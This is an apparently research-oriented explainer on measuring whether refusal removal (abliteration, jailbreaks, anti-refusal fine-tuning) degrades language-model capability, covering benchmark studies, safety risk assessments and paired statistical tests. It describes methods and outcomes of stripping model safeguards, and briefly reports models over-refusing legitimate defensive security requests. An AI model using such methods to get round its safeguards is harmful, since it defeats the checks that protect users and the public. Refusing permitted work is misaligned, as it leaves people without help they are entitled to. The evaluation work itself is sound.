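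A widely downloaded edited version of Qwen3.5-27B lost much more on TruthfulQA than on MMLU. Its MMLU score fell by 0.66 points, from 84.44% to 83.78%. Within MMLU, humanities subjects fell by 1.42 points, while the group of miscellaneous subjects rose by 0.48. On TruthfulQA, the MC1 score fell by 5.75 points, from 40.27% to 34.52%, and the MC2 score fell by 6.87. Whether the loss appears negligible or substantial therefore depends on which of the two benchmarks a tester runs.

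TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited. They also fell in all 12 edited models that Abliterlitics tested, by 1.6 to 17.2 points. Those 12 were made from the same original model, some of them with related tools, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence, but chance can't explain why every score fell.

It is less clear what the models have lost. The edit may have removed the information that the popular answers are false, or it may have left that information intact and made the models more likely to affirm claims. Many correct options on TruthfulQA negate or qualify a claim, and many incorrect ones affirm it. Refusals also contain negations and qualifications, so an edit that makes a model less likely to begin with "I cannot" might also make it less likely to select an answer that begins with "There is no evidence".

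An edit that makes a model more agreeable could lower its TruthfulQA score a great deal without any loss of knowledge. Imagine a test with 100 true statements and 100 common misconceptions. The original model accepts 80 of the true statements and 20 of the misconceptions, so it scores 80% overall. After the edit, it accepts 90 of the true statements and 32 of the misconceptions. Its overall score barely changes, to 79%, but its score on the misconceptions alone drops from 80% to 68%. TruthfulQA resembles a test made up only of the misconceptions. If the model had lost knowledge, it would also reject more of the true statements.

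None of the tests described here included true statements in this way, so they can't settle the question. The small changes on MMLU are evidence against a broad loss of knowledge, since MMLU also tests facts and its correct options don't usually contradict a popular belief. A loss confined to the subjects that TruthfulQA covers is still possible. In the Abliterlitics audit, the three models with the largest falls on TruthfulQA (7.3, 14.3 and 17.2 points) were also among the four that often failed to finish GSM8K problems. General damage probably explains part of the largest falls, even if a change in readiness to assert explains many of the smaller ones.

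Under either explanation, the edited model's answers are less accurate. Someone who asks it whether juice fasts work is more likely to get a false answer, even if the model still has the knowledge to answer correctly. The explanation matters more for predicting what else has changed. A model that has lost knowledge of certain facts should do worse on other tests of those facts, while one that agrees too readily should do worse wherever the right response is to object, such as when a user asks it to build on a mistaken calculation.

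### Changed behaviour with unchanged scores

Some changes in an edited model are not errors, because the task has no answer key. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a preprint, gave two models and their edited versions the role of research director at an investment fund. Each model read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. It then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The study covered 60 companies over 18 weeks and sampled each model five times for each company in each week, for 5,400 decisions per model. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

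The table gives the difference between each edited model and its original, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change after refusal removal | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals. The market's 15.4% rise over the period can't account for the difference, because the edited and original models read the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Gemma's average confidence hardly changed, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Qwen became clearly more confident. The same publisher had edited both models, so Fafuła attributes this contrast to differences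 between the originals.

The edited models also used fewer words of doubt when prompted to state a weakness in their own decision. For Qwen, the rate fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words. Fafuła finalized the word list after collecting the data, so this result is exploratory.

Fafuła checked how well the models followed the instructions to find out whether the edits had simply damaged them. All four models produced correctly formatted output every time. The edited Gemma gave the required number of risks in 97% of cases, down from 100% before the edit, and named a concrete event or price that would change its conclusion in 85%, down from 95%. Qwen's results on these checks were the same before and after the edit, but its confidence shifted much more than Gemma's.

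These checks rule out a failure to follow instructions as the cause, at least for Qwen, but they don't test knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to weigh conflicting reports. Fafuła argues that damage would produce noise and broken formatting instead of a consistent shift. But a model that had become worse at weighing evidence might fall back on a default answer, and a default of "up" would look like optimism. Accuracy can't show whether damage caused the shift, because weekly share prices are nearly unpredictable and none of the four models showed any skill at predicting them. The study covers only one task, in Polish, with edits from one publisher.

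The optimism may be related to the lower TruthfulQA scores. Fafuła acknowledges that it could reflect a general shift towards positive or agreeable answers, unrelated to finance. Such a shift would also make a model more likely to affirm popular misconceptions. Nobody has yet tested the same edited models for both optimism and TruthfulQA performance.

Fafuła caught two mistakes that could also affect other comparisons of published models. The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions at the start of each prompt, so Fafuła discarded that model's entire run and repeated it with the original's template. An earlier pilot had used copies of an original and an edited model compressed with different software, and had suggested that the edit eliminated reports of low confidence. With uncompressed models, the edited Gemma reported low confidence more often than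 the original. In both cases, the comparison had mixed the effects of the edit with those of the template or compression. People who download a published model get its template and compression too, so testing the files as published is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether refusal removal itself caused the harm.

Nguyen and colleagues found another large change in behaviour while MMLU scores stayed steady. They started models' answers to harmful requests with words the models had not generated, let the models continue, and then asked whether they had meant to say that. They asked the same question about answers written without interference. The original Llama-3.1-8B replied that it had meant 56.2% of its unforced answers and 28.6% of the forced ones. After refusal removal, the figure was 60.6% for both, so its replies no longer distinguished between them, while its MMLU score rose by half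 a point.

In Gemma-3-27B, the difference between unforced and forced answers was 13.1 points before any edit and 2.4 points after refusal removal. It averaged 17.6 points across ten control edits that erased random directions, so the loss was specific to refusal removal. In Qwen3-14B, a difference of 41.8 points disappeared after both refusal removal and the random edits. Erasing almost any direction seems to have been enough to change how that model described its own answers, and the random edit lowered its MMLU score by only 0.6 points.

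## Requests the original model refused

Benchmarks of general capability compare the edited model with the original on questions that the original tries to answer. But people remove refusals to get answers to requests that the original declined, so for those requests there is no original answer to compare with. An edited model could match the original on mathematics and coding and still answer these requests badly.

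### A distance with nothing to measure from

Suppose the original model starts its reply to a request it refuses with "I'm", the beginning of a refusal, 98% of the time, and with "To" the other 2%. Two edited models both reduce "I'm" to 0.1%. The first starts with "To" 90% of the time and goes on to answer correctly. The second starts with "To" only 5% of the time and puts nearly all the remaining probability on a nonsense token. The first-token KL is nearly the same for both, at 6.67 nats for the first and 6.73 for the second. An edit that changed nothing would get zero, the best possible value, and the model would still refuse.

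When the original model refused a request, comparing its whole answer with the edited model's doesn't show whether capability was preserved, because the original's answer is only a refusal. The teacher-forced log-ratio would measure how much less likely the edited model is to write that refusal, which is another way of measuring whether refusals fell. A developer who also has a version of the model that never refuses could measure the edited model's distance from that version instead. But two models can give different correct answers, so the developer would still need an answer key to check the edited model's answers.

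A KL divergence on harmless prompts does have a reference, but it leaves out the requests that the edit was for, which the edit may well disturb the most. Erasing a direction changes the model's activations by the amount of that direction present, and a refusal direction is more strongly present in requests that the model refuses than in harmless ones, such as requests for recipes. Only a correctness score can show whether the larger change on refused requests removed just the refusal or some of the ability too.

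### Answering is not the same as answering well

A low refusal rate shows only that the model now answers, and those answers can still be wrong, evasive or incoherent.

Many studies add a second program that labels answers as harmful or safe, but its labels often disagree with those from refusal detection. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, compared the two on 91,090 answers to harmful requests and found 9,653 disagreements. In 92% of these, the answer contained no recognised refusal but the program rated it safe. Such an answer might be a polite evasion, harmless advice or nonsense. The study also counted refusals as coherent only if their perplexity was below 50, but repetitive text can easily pass this test.

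In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), the second program added nothing because it detected whether the model had answered and could not show whether the answer was any good. On harmful requests, the share of responses it flagged was within one percentage point of the share that were not refusals. On harmless requests, where every flag is a mistake, it flagged 61% to 70% of responses.

Young found in 2026 that outright collapse was rare, with at most 0.6% of any main edited model's answers being empty, repetitive or unprintable. However, in the main part of the study, a classifier judged only 75.1% of non-refusals to be harmful. Across all 42 main edited models, about two-thirds of non-refusals reached the 512-token limit, so nobody could check how they ended. Refusals also became harder to count. A keyword search and an automatic judge agreed fairly well on the original models' answers,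 scoring 0.73 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the score fell to 0.39 on the edited models' answers. Without human labels, the study couldn't determine which method was right.

Young also cites a security study in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on the security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Using compliance to measure skill would have greatly overstated the gain.

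### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics

Answers to dangerous requests are hard to grade because only an expert can judge whether they are correct, and the grader also needs to know how well the model would have answered if it had never learned to refuse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions on subjects with known answers. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, usually through the prompt alone.

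They first recorded the scores of models that answered mathematics questions normally. They then trained copies to refuse mathematics, and the copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters refused about 95% of grade-school problems. Finally, they used various methods to get past the refusals and marked the answers against the known solutions. They repeated the experiment with multiple-choice biology questions, and in some versions they instructed the model to refuse instead of training it to.

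The design gives two separate results, the share of questions that the model answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues call the relative loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the refusal is undone) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only answered questions, so it doesn't penalise a method for often failing to get an answer. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. The most damaging method cut that accuracy by 91%, leaving about 8% of the model's answers correct. Counting only refusals would have recorded each wrong answer as a success.

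Across the study, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Methods that obtained answers equally often could differ greatly in the share of answers that were right, and the team found no clear correlation between the two rates. The loss was not smaller for larger models or consistently greater on harder problems.

A loss of accuracy could also come from the training that taught the model to refuse. To check, the team tested refusing models on subjects they hadn't been trained to refuse. A model trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, up from 83.6% before the training. One trained to refuse biology scored 87.0% on easy competition mathematics, down from 88.5%. The team considered these differences insignificant. The gentlest methods also restored nearly all the original accuracy on the refused subject, so the training can't have destroyed the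 model's ability in it.

Refusals that researchers add for an experiment may differ from those a developer builds in, so the team also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They reworded grade-school math problems to mention illicit subjects while requiring the same arithmetic, and the model refused 92.8% of them. For comparison, they made another version that mentioned unicorns and magic potions, which are just as odd in a math problem but give no reason to refuse. When the model answered the problems it had first refused, its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on this second version.

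Other evidence on prompt-based methods is mixed. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks: StrongREJECT, which found that such methods lowered MMLU scores, and AgentHarm, which found little loss but tried only one method. The large losses of 2025 may not hold for newer models, judging by the title of a more recent paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026).

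### From prompts to edited weights

The 92% figure is weak evidence about edited models. A prompt-based method changes the text the model reads but not its weights, so the model may fail because the added or altered text distracts it from the question. An edited model gets the question in its ordinary form, but its ability may suffer because the edit changed the weights or activations it uses to work out the answer. That damage would be present on every request.

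One method in the study did change the weights. The team trained the refusing models further until they answered again, and this largely preserved their accuracy in both mathematics and biology. This is the closest result to refusal removal, and it is reassuring, but the conditions were favourable. The extra training used legitimate questions and answers from the refused subject, so the models practised the kind of task the team then tested. The refusals were also new and came from brief training on fewer than 10,000 examples. A developer's own refusal training is usually far more extensive and may be harder to undo without harming capability. The study didn't test direct edits to a model's internals.

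The models had learned mathematics thoroughly before anyone trained them to refuse it, but developers sometimes filter dangerous material out of training data. A model that answers a dangerous request poorly after refusal removal may therefore never have learned the material needed for a better answer.

The study shows that a model can stop refusing questions on a subject and still get most of them wrong. Its design would work for any kind of edit. A tester would train a model to refuse mathematics questions, remove the refusals, and compare its mathematics score with its score before the refusal training.

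### When a damaged model looks safe

In a risk assessment, even modest damage from the edit can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer would be concerned by a score of 50% or more on a test of some hazardous skill, and the model would score 56% with its abilities intact. If the developer's method of removing refusals lowers that score by 15%, to 47.6%, the result falls below the threshold. After release, someone who removes the refusals with a less damaging method could have a model that scores 56%. A low score from an edited model may therefore reflect only the edit, though a high score is good evidence that the original has the ability.

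Wallace and colleagues guarded against this error in several ways when they assessed gpt-oss for OpenAI in 2025. Their GPQA check covers only harmless science, so it can't show whether the model kept its ability on subjects it used to refuse. But the released model refused a substantial share of questions on only one of their four main biology tests, so the other three allow a comparison before and after modification on material near the subject of concern.

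On the fourth test, the released model scored zero because of its refusals, and the team compared the modified model with human experts instead. The experts scored about 20%. The modified model scored higher, which would be unlikely if its knowledge of biology were badly damaged. This comparison did not depend on the original model's answers.

Besides removing the refusals of the modified model in that comparison, the team trained it on biology and improved its use of a web browser to find out the most that a capable attacker could achieve. This extra training might have repaired any damage from refusal removal, and because of it the final score can't isolate the effect of refusal removal. The team acknowledge that they may still have underestimated the model, since their training sets were small and their tools simple.

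OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, so a low score could have reflected missing knowledge. To check this, the team gave the same anti-refusal training to OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. But gpt-oss performed about as well on the biology tests as its general ability would suggest.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that anyone assessing an open-weight model should test the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make. It reports that gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after such modifications.

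Developers of closed models face the same problem when they want to know what a model could do without its safeguards. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes testing several "helpful-only" versions without safeguards and other harmlessness training, versions with broad safety training, and the final release candidate. Testing all three kinds is a sensible precaution, because damage to one version may not affect the others and the developer can use the highest score. But the versions came from different points in training, so a difference between two scores doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

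Published edited models pose a similar difficulty, because the editing may have changed more than their refusals. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions that refuse less, using the same tasks, the same software and fixed rules for checking whether each task was complete. It notes that, for this reason, these versions are not perfect stand-ins for the original models without refusals.

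A test may understate what a model can do even if removing refusals did not damage it. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* points out that developers sometimes withhold tools the model would need, or run tests in which it gives up early or formats its answer wrongly.

### When refusals lower the original's score

The opposite error occurs if the original model refuses some benchmark questions. The grader marks those refusals wrong, so removing them raises the score even if the model has learned nothing. The table shows an imaginary benchmark of 1,000 questions. The original model refuses 100 of them, which are no harder than the rest.

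| Version | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 900 | 80% | 72% |
| Edited model, undamaged | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Edited model, damaged | 1,000 | 74% | 74% |

The damaged model appears to have gained two points, although it gets more of its answers wrong. A tester who saw only the final column would conclude that the edit did no harm.

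Models refuse some legitimate tasks often enough to lower their benchmark scores. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refuse to help people defend computer systems. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests about reading logs. On a benchmark about making systems harder to attack, an original model that refused at the same rate could score at most 56.2%, however skilled it was.

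Refusals can also affect scores on ordinary science tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, tested Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that can send a request to another model if it is flagged as unsafe. This happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly on science questions from tests that included GPQA. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ranking dropped significantly wherever testers counted refusals as failures. Models differ in what they refuse, so this doesn't show that gpt-oss refused any GPQA questions. But a tester who uses GPQA to check an edit should first count how many questions the original model refused.

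That count can be wrong too. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) estimated how much safety training lowers 26 models' measured knowledge of different cultures. Human reviewers checked 500 responses that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 contained a substantive answer. Correcting for this kind of error reduced the average estimated loss from 7.3 points to 6.2, and one small model's from 20.5 points to 1.9.

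This bias could easily arise in practice. In Young's 2026 study, refusals on 350 harmless prompts, many written to resemble harmful ones, fell significantly after editing in 41 of the 42 main models. Any benchmark with similar questions would have favoured the edited versions.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise in their model's biology scores partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused a test question, so removing refusals could not raise its score by making it answer more questions. Even after training aimed at cybersecurity, the model's score on the hardest set of challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error.

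## What a capability test needs to support the claim

To show that removing refusals reduced performance on named tasks by less than a stated amount, a tester needs tasks that would reveal damage, the same test conditions for the original and modified models, and enough answers to rule out a larger drop.

### Tasks that would reveal damage

At least some of the tasks should require the model to write long answers. Mathematics problems work well because, as Young points out in the 2025 comparison, a small disturbance partway through the working can lead to a wrong final answer. The same is true of programming problems, which software can grade by running the code. The test should also include factual recall, since an edit could damage it without affecting arithmetic, but one-letter answers like those in Nguyen and colleagues' MMLU check aren't enough on their own.

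Young's 2026 study tested edited models on a better set of benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU, on which the models wrote out their working), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python problems). However, Young switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the study couldn't detect the unfinished reasoning that Abliterlitics found.

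The tester should not use the test tasks to choose the edit, because a score used to select a model overstates how good the model is. Testing subjects that the original model refused requires a separate design, such as teaching a model to refuse mathematics and then removing the refusals.

### The same conditions for both models

The original and modified models should get the same questions with the same chat template, numerical precision, decoding rule, answer limit and reasoning mode. A difference in any of these can change the score by itself.

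The rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text matters just as much. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, kept one model's GSM8K answers fixed and changed only this rule, which raised the score from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one benchmark, but the change was larger than any effect of compression in the study. A tester should therefore read a sample of the answers marked wrong for each model.

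The limit on answer length should be high enough for the original model to finish nearly every answer. Empty, looping and unfinished answers then count as failures for both models, because they leave the user without an answer. Refusals also count as failures, but the tester should report how many there were, since the modified model can gain points by answering questions the original refused, and those gains can hide a loss of capability.

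Some answers will flip between right and wrong even if nothing relevant has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unmodified Llama-3.1 8B again with the same command, then with different software, on one processor instead of eight, and on another type of processor. In theory none of this affects the answers, but rounding errors flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of them. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If such a comparison shows a clear loss, something is wrong with the test.

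### How precisely one benchmark measures a loss

Suppose the original model solves 923 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, or 70%, and the edited model solves 922. A different set of 1,319 similar problems would have given slightly different scores, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.26 percentage points here.

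*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes two ways to compare models. The simpler one treats the scores as independent, as if each model had taken a different test. The standard error of the difference is √(1.26² + 1.26²), or 1.78 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 3.5 points. The edited model scored 0.1 points lower, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 3.6 points lower than the original's to 3.4 points higher.

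But the models took the same test, and they mostly find the same problems easy. A *paired* comparison makes use of this by matching the results problem by problem:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 883 | 40 |
| Original model wrong | 39 | 357 |

The models agree on 1,240 problems, which add nothing to the difference between them. The uncertainty comes from the 79 flips. With b answers lost and c gained, the standard error of the difference is:

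√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 0.67 points, so the interval extends 1.3 points either way, from −1.4 to +1.2. It is less than half as wide as the unpaired interval calculated from the same answers. The paired calculation requires the result for every question, so anyone who publishes a comparison should release those results along with the totals. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with per-question results for the tasks the claim covered.

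Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but translations of the same question are not, because a model that fails it in English will often fail it in German too. On MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems in ten languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when grouping each problem with its translations, compared with 0.86 points from the formula for independent questions.

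Random sampling of answers adds further noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance of the score. Each additional answer has less effect, because averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making the sampling less random just to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour under test.

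### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired right-or-wrong results is *McNemar's test* (1947), which uses only the flips. If an edit leaves accuracy unchanged, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Among 79 flips, there would then be a 50% chance of 40 or more losses, so 40 losses and 39 gains are no evidence of damage. A result of 52 losses and 27 gains is strong evidence that accuracy fell, because the chance of at least 52 losses would be only about 0.3%.

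Kübler and colleagues applied the test to compressed models, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Two copies of Llama-3.1 8B had flipped answers on almost the same share of questions, 8.7% and 9.0%. Gains and losses balanced in one copy, but about 54% of the flips in the other were losses, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. If gains and losses were equally likely, an imbalance that large would occur less than once in 50,000 trials. Counting flips, which Dutta and colleagues proposed as a warning sign, would not have revealed this difference between the copies.

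### Testing against a tolerated loss

McNemar's test can provide evidence of a loss, but a nonsignificant result is not evidence that capability was preserved, because a small test seldom detects a loss. Suppose a tester uses 100 questions, and the edited model loses eight correct answers and gains four. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least eight of the twelve changes would be losses 19% of the time, so the tester reports no significant difference. But the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −10.7 to +2.7 points, so the result is compatible with a serious loss.

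With many questions, the test can also detect differences too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four models, but each difference was at most 4.8 points, within the study's 10-point equivalence margin.

A claim that capability was preserved therefore needs a *non-inferiority test*. Before running the benchmark, the tester sets a *margin*, the largest loss in score that would not matter. The edited model passes only if the 95% interval for its change in score includes no loss equal to or greater than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this test for claims that a cheaper method is as accurate as an expensive one.

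With a margin of 2 points, the GSM8K example passes in the paired comparison, where the interval reaches down to −1.4, but fails in the unpaired one, where it reaches −3.6. The edited model is the same in both, but the unpaired comparison leaves too much uncertainty to support the claim.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could see an interval reaching −2.6 points and choose a margin of 3 points to fit it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a margin of 2 points before making its comparisons and notes that regulators require the same order in non-inferiority trials. When a reviewer of *PRISM* (2026) suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were known, the paper tested it but labelled the outcome exploratory.

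Two points is only a round number. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement. In a risk assessment, for example, a developer whose edited model scores three points below the level of concern can't overlook a three-point loss. A tester with no natural margin can instead report the smallest one that the results support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the GSM8K example, that is 1.4 points.

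None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit had a margin set in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible". But Singh estimates that ten of the 11 claims with enough information to check were based on tests with enough questions for a margin of 2 points.

### How many questions are enough

A tester can estimate the necessary number of questions from the share of answers likely to flip. If the edit does no harm, the number that gives the edited model an 80% chance of passing is about:

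n = 7.85 × (share of answers that flip) / margin²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Share of answers that flip | Questions for a 2-point margin | Questions for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 590 | 2,350 |
| 6% | 1,180 | 4,710 |
| 12% | 2,350 | 9,420 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 15,700 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. If the edit really lowers the score by one point, showing that the loss is below two points also takes four times as many questions as it would if the edit had no effect on the score.

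By this formula, the 1,319 problems in GSM8K are enough to test for a 2-point margin if no more than 6.7% of the answers flip. In the 8-bit copy of Command R+, 12.4% flipped. An edited model with that many flips and no loss of accuracy would pass the test only about half the time.

Singh collected 1,707 single-task comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of flips was 7.7% on GSM8K, 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA. MMLU therefore needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA, although GPQA is harder. Singh warns against applying these figures to other kinds of change, so anyone testing refusal removal should first measure flips on a small sample.

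Many existing tests are too small to show that a model's score stayed within a 2-point margin. Young's 2026 study used 500 problems from GSM8K and all 164 from HumanEval. If 6% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the confidence intervals would extend 2.1 points either way on GSM8K and 3.7 on HumanEval, so even a model with an unchanged score would fail to meet the margin. Young treats differences of one or two points in that study as noise.

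### Several benchmarks at once

An average over benchmarks can hide a large loss in one skill. In Young's 2026 study, no main edited model lost more than 4.2 points on average over the five benchmarks, but one version of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on MBPP. That loss lowers a five-benchmark average by only 2.6 points.

The most damaged model in the study, a version of Gemma-4-31B from an additional experiment, lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. Its average across these four benchmarks and GSM8K fell by 21.4 points, which implies that its GSM8K score hardly changed. Someone who tested only grade-school mathematics with GSM8K would have missed the large drop in programming ability.

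Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to test for a loss across benchmarks. Pooling all the flips into one McNemar test is best for detecting a small loss that affects every benchmark. If only one skill has suffered, it is better to take the benchmark with the clearest drop and calculate how often the clearest of several drops would be that large by chance. Fisher's method, which combines the probabilities from separate tests, is a compromise between the two. For one 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B, the pooled test gave a probability of 21%, which is no evidence of a loss, but the test of the clearest drop gave 1.4%.

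Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If an edit does nothing, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. Young used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With five tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on.

A test against a tolerated loss is meant to keep a damaged model from passing. Suppose the claim is that no benchmark fell by 2 points or more, and the tester requires every benchmark's confidence interval to rule out a loss that large. The tester doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a model with such a loss on one benchmark would still have to pass that benchmark's test, and it has at most about a 2.5% chance of doing so. But requiring a pass on every benchmark also makes an undamaged model more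 likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all, so each test needs more questions.

A tester who makes a separate claim for each benchmark that passes needs to correct for multiple comparisons. *PRISM* made five such claims, so it used 98% confidence intervals instead of the 90% intervals usual for an equivalence test.

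### Repeating the edit

The intervals above describe one edited model. Editing often involves random choices, so a second attempt produces a different model. Young repeated ten edits with a new random seed, and the share of harmful prompts that the model refused changed significantly in all ten, by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Capability may vary less than refusal rates.

To measure how much capability varies between compression runs, Singh compressed four models five times with each of two methods, tuning the compression on a different random sample of text each time. With one method, Llama-3.2 3B's MMLU scores varied by up to 6.4 points. On MMLU, the variation between runs was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. In five of eight comparisons, which method did better depended on the run.

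Someone who publishes a single edited model has to test only that model, but a researcher who claims that a method of removing refusals preserves capability has to repeat the edit, preferably on several models, and report how much the scores vary. Testing a single run on thousands more questions doesn't measure that variation. A control edit of similar size elsewhere in the model helps to show whether removing refusals in particular caused a loss.

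### Where perplexity and KL divergence belong

Evaluators should measure perplexity before running the benchmarks, because it takes little compute and can reveal broken text. A divergence computed over whole answers is useful alongside the benchmarks, because it can help evaluators decide what to examine more closely. Across 56 edited models in Young's 2026 study, the change in average benchmark score had a rank correlation of −0.48 with the teacher-forced log-ratio (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24) and −0.03 with first-token KL (−0.29 to +0.24). The log-ratio therefore gives some information about capability, though with many exceptions.

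A tester can compute the KL divergence separately for mathematics, code and each language, and read the passages where it is largest. If answers in Portuguese diverge five times as much as answers in English, a Portuguese benchmark is worth adding. The divergence might only reflect a harmless change of style, and the tester has to grade answers to find out.

### Cost, contamination and narrowness

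The computation that benchmarks require is a fair reason to rely on perplexity and KL when choosing among hundreds of versions of a model. It is a weaker reason for someone who publishes one edited model and says its capability is intact. The five benchmarks in Young's 2026 study require 2,705 answers from each model, and the original has to produce its answers only once, however many edited versions are compared with it. In Singh's data, a paired comparison needs about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one.

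To shorten a test further, Kübler and colleagues had the original Llama-3.1 8B answer the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness. It was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the flips in one compressed copy and 89% in another. The shortcut is riskier for refusal removal, because an edit that damages a model's handling of negation could spoil answers that the original always gets right, and the shortened test would omit those questions.

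Contamination means that a model saw the benchmark's questions during training. It raises the scores of both the original and edited models, so it distorts a comparison between them less than it distorts either score. But a model might still give memorised answers after an edit has damaged its reasoning, and the test would not detect the damage. If the edit involved further training, the new training data may also have contained the questions, which would raise only the edited model's score. Newly written problems, or old ones with the numbers changed, reduce both risks.

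Each benchmark tests a narrow range of tasks, and no statistical method can change that. Testing on more benchmarks supports a broader claim. The tester should name the benchmarks in the claim, as in "accuracy on GSM8K fell by less than 2 points", because a reader can't check a claim as general as "capability was preserved".

### What each measure can support

| Measure | What it can support | What it can't support |
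|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on a fixed text | The model's prediction of this kind of text has not collapsed | The model's own answers are as good as before |
| First-token KL | Answers to these prompts begin much as before | The rest of each answer is correct |
| Token-averaged KL or teacher-forced log-ratio | Predictions moved more on some kinds of text than on others | The change made answers better or worse |
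| Number of answer flips | Many or few results changed between right and wrong | Accuracy fell, unless losses and gains are counted separately |
| "No significant difference" in a benchmark score | This test did not detect a loss | There was no loss that matters |
| Paired benchmark results that pass a margin set in advance | The loss on this kind of task is smaller than the margin | Skills outside the benchmark are intact |
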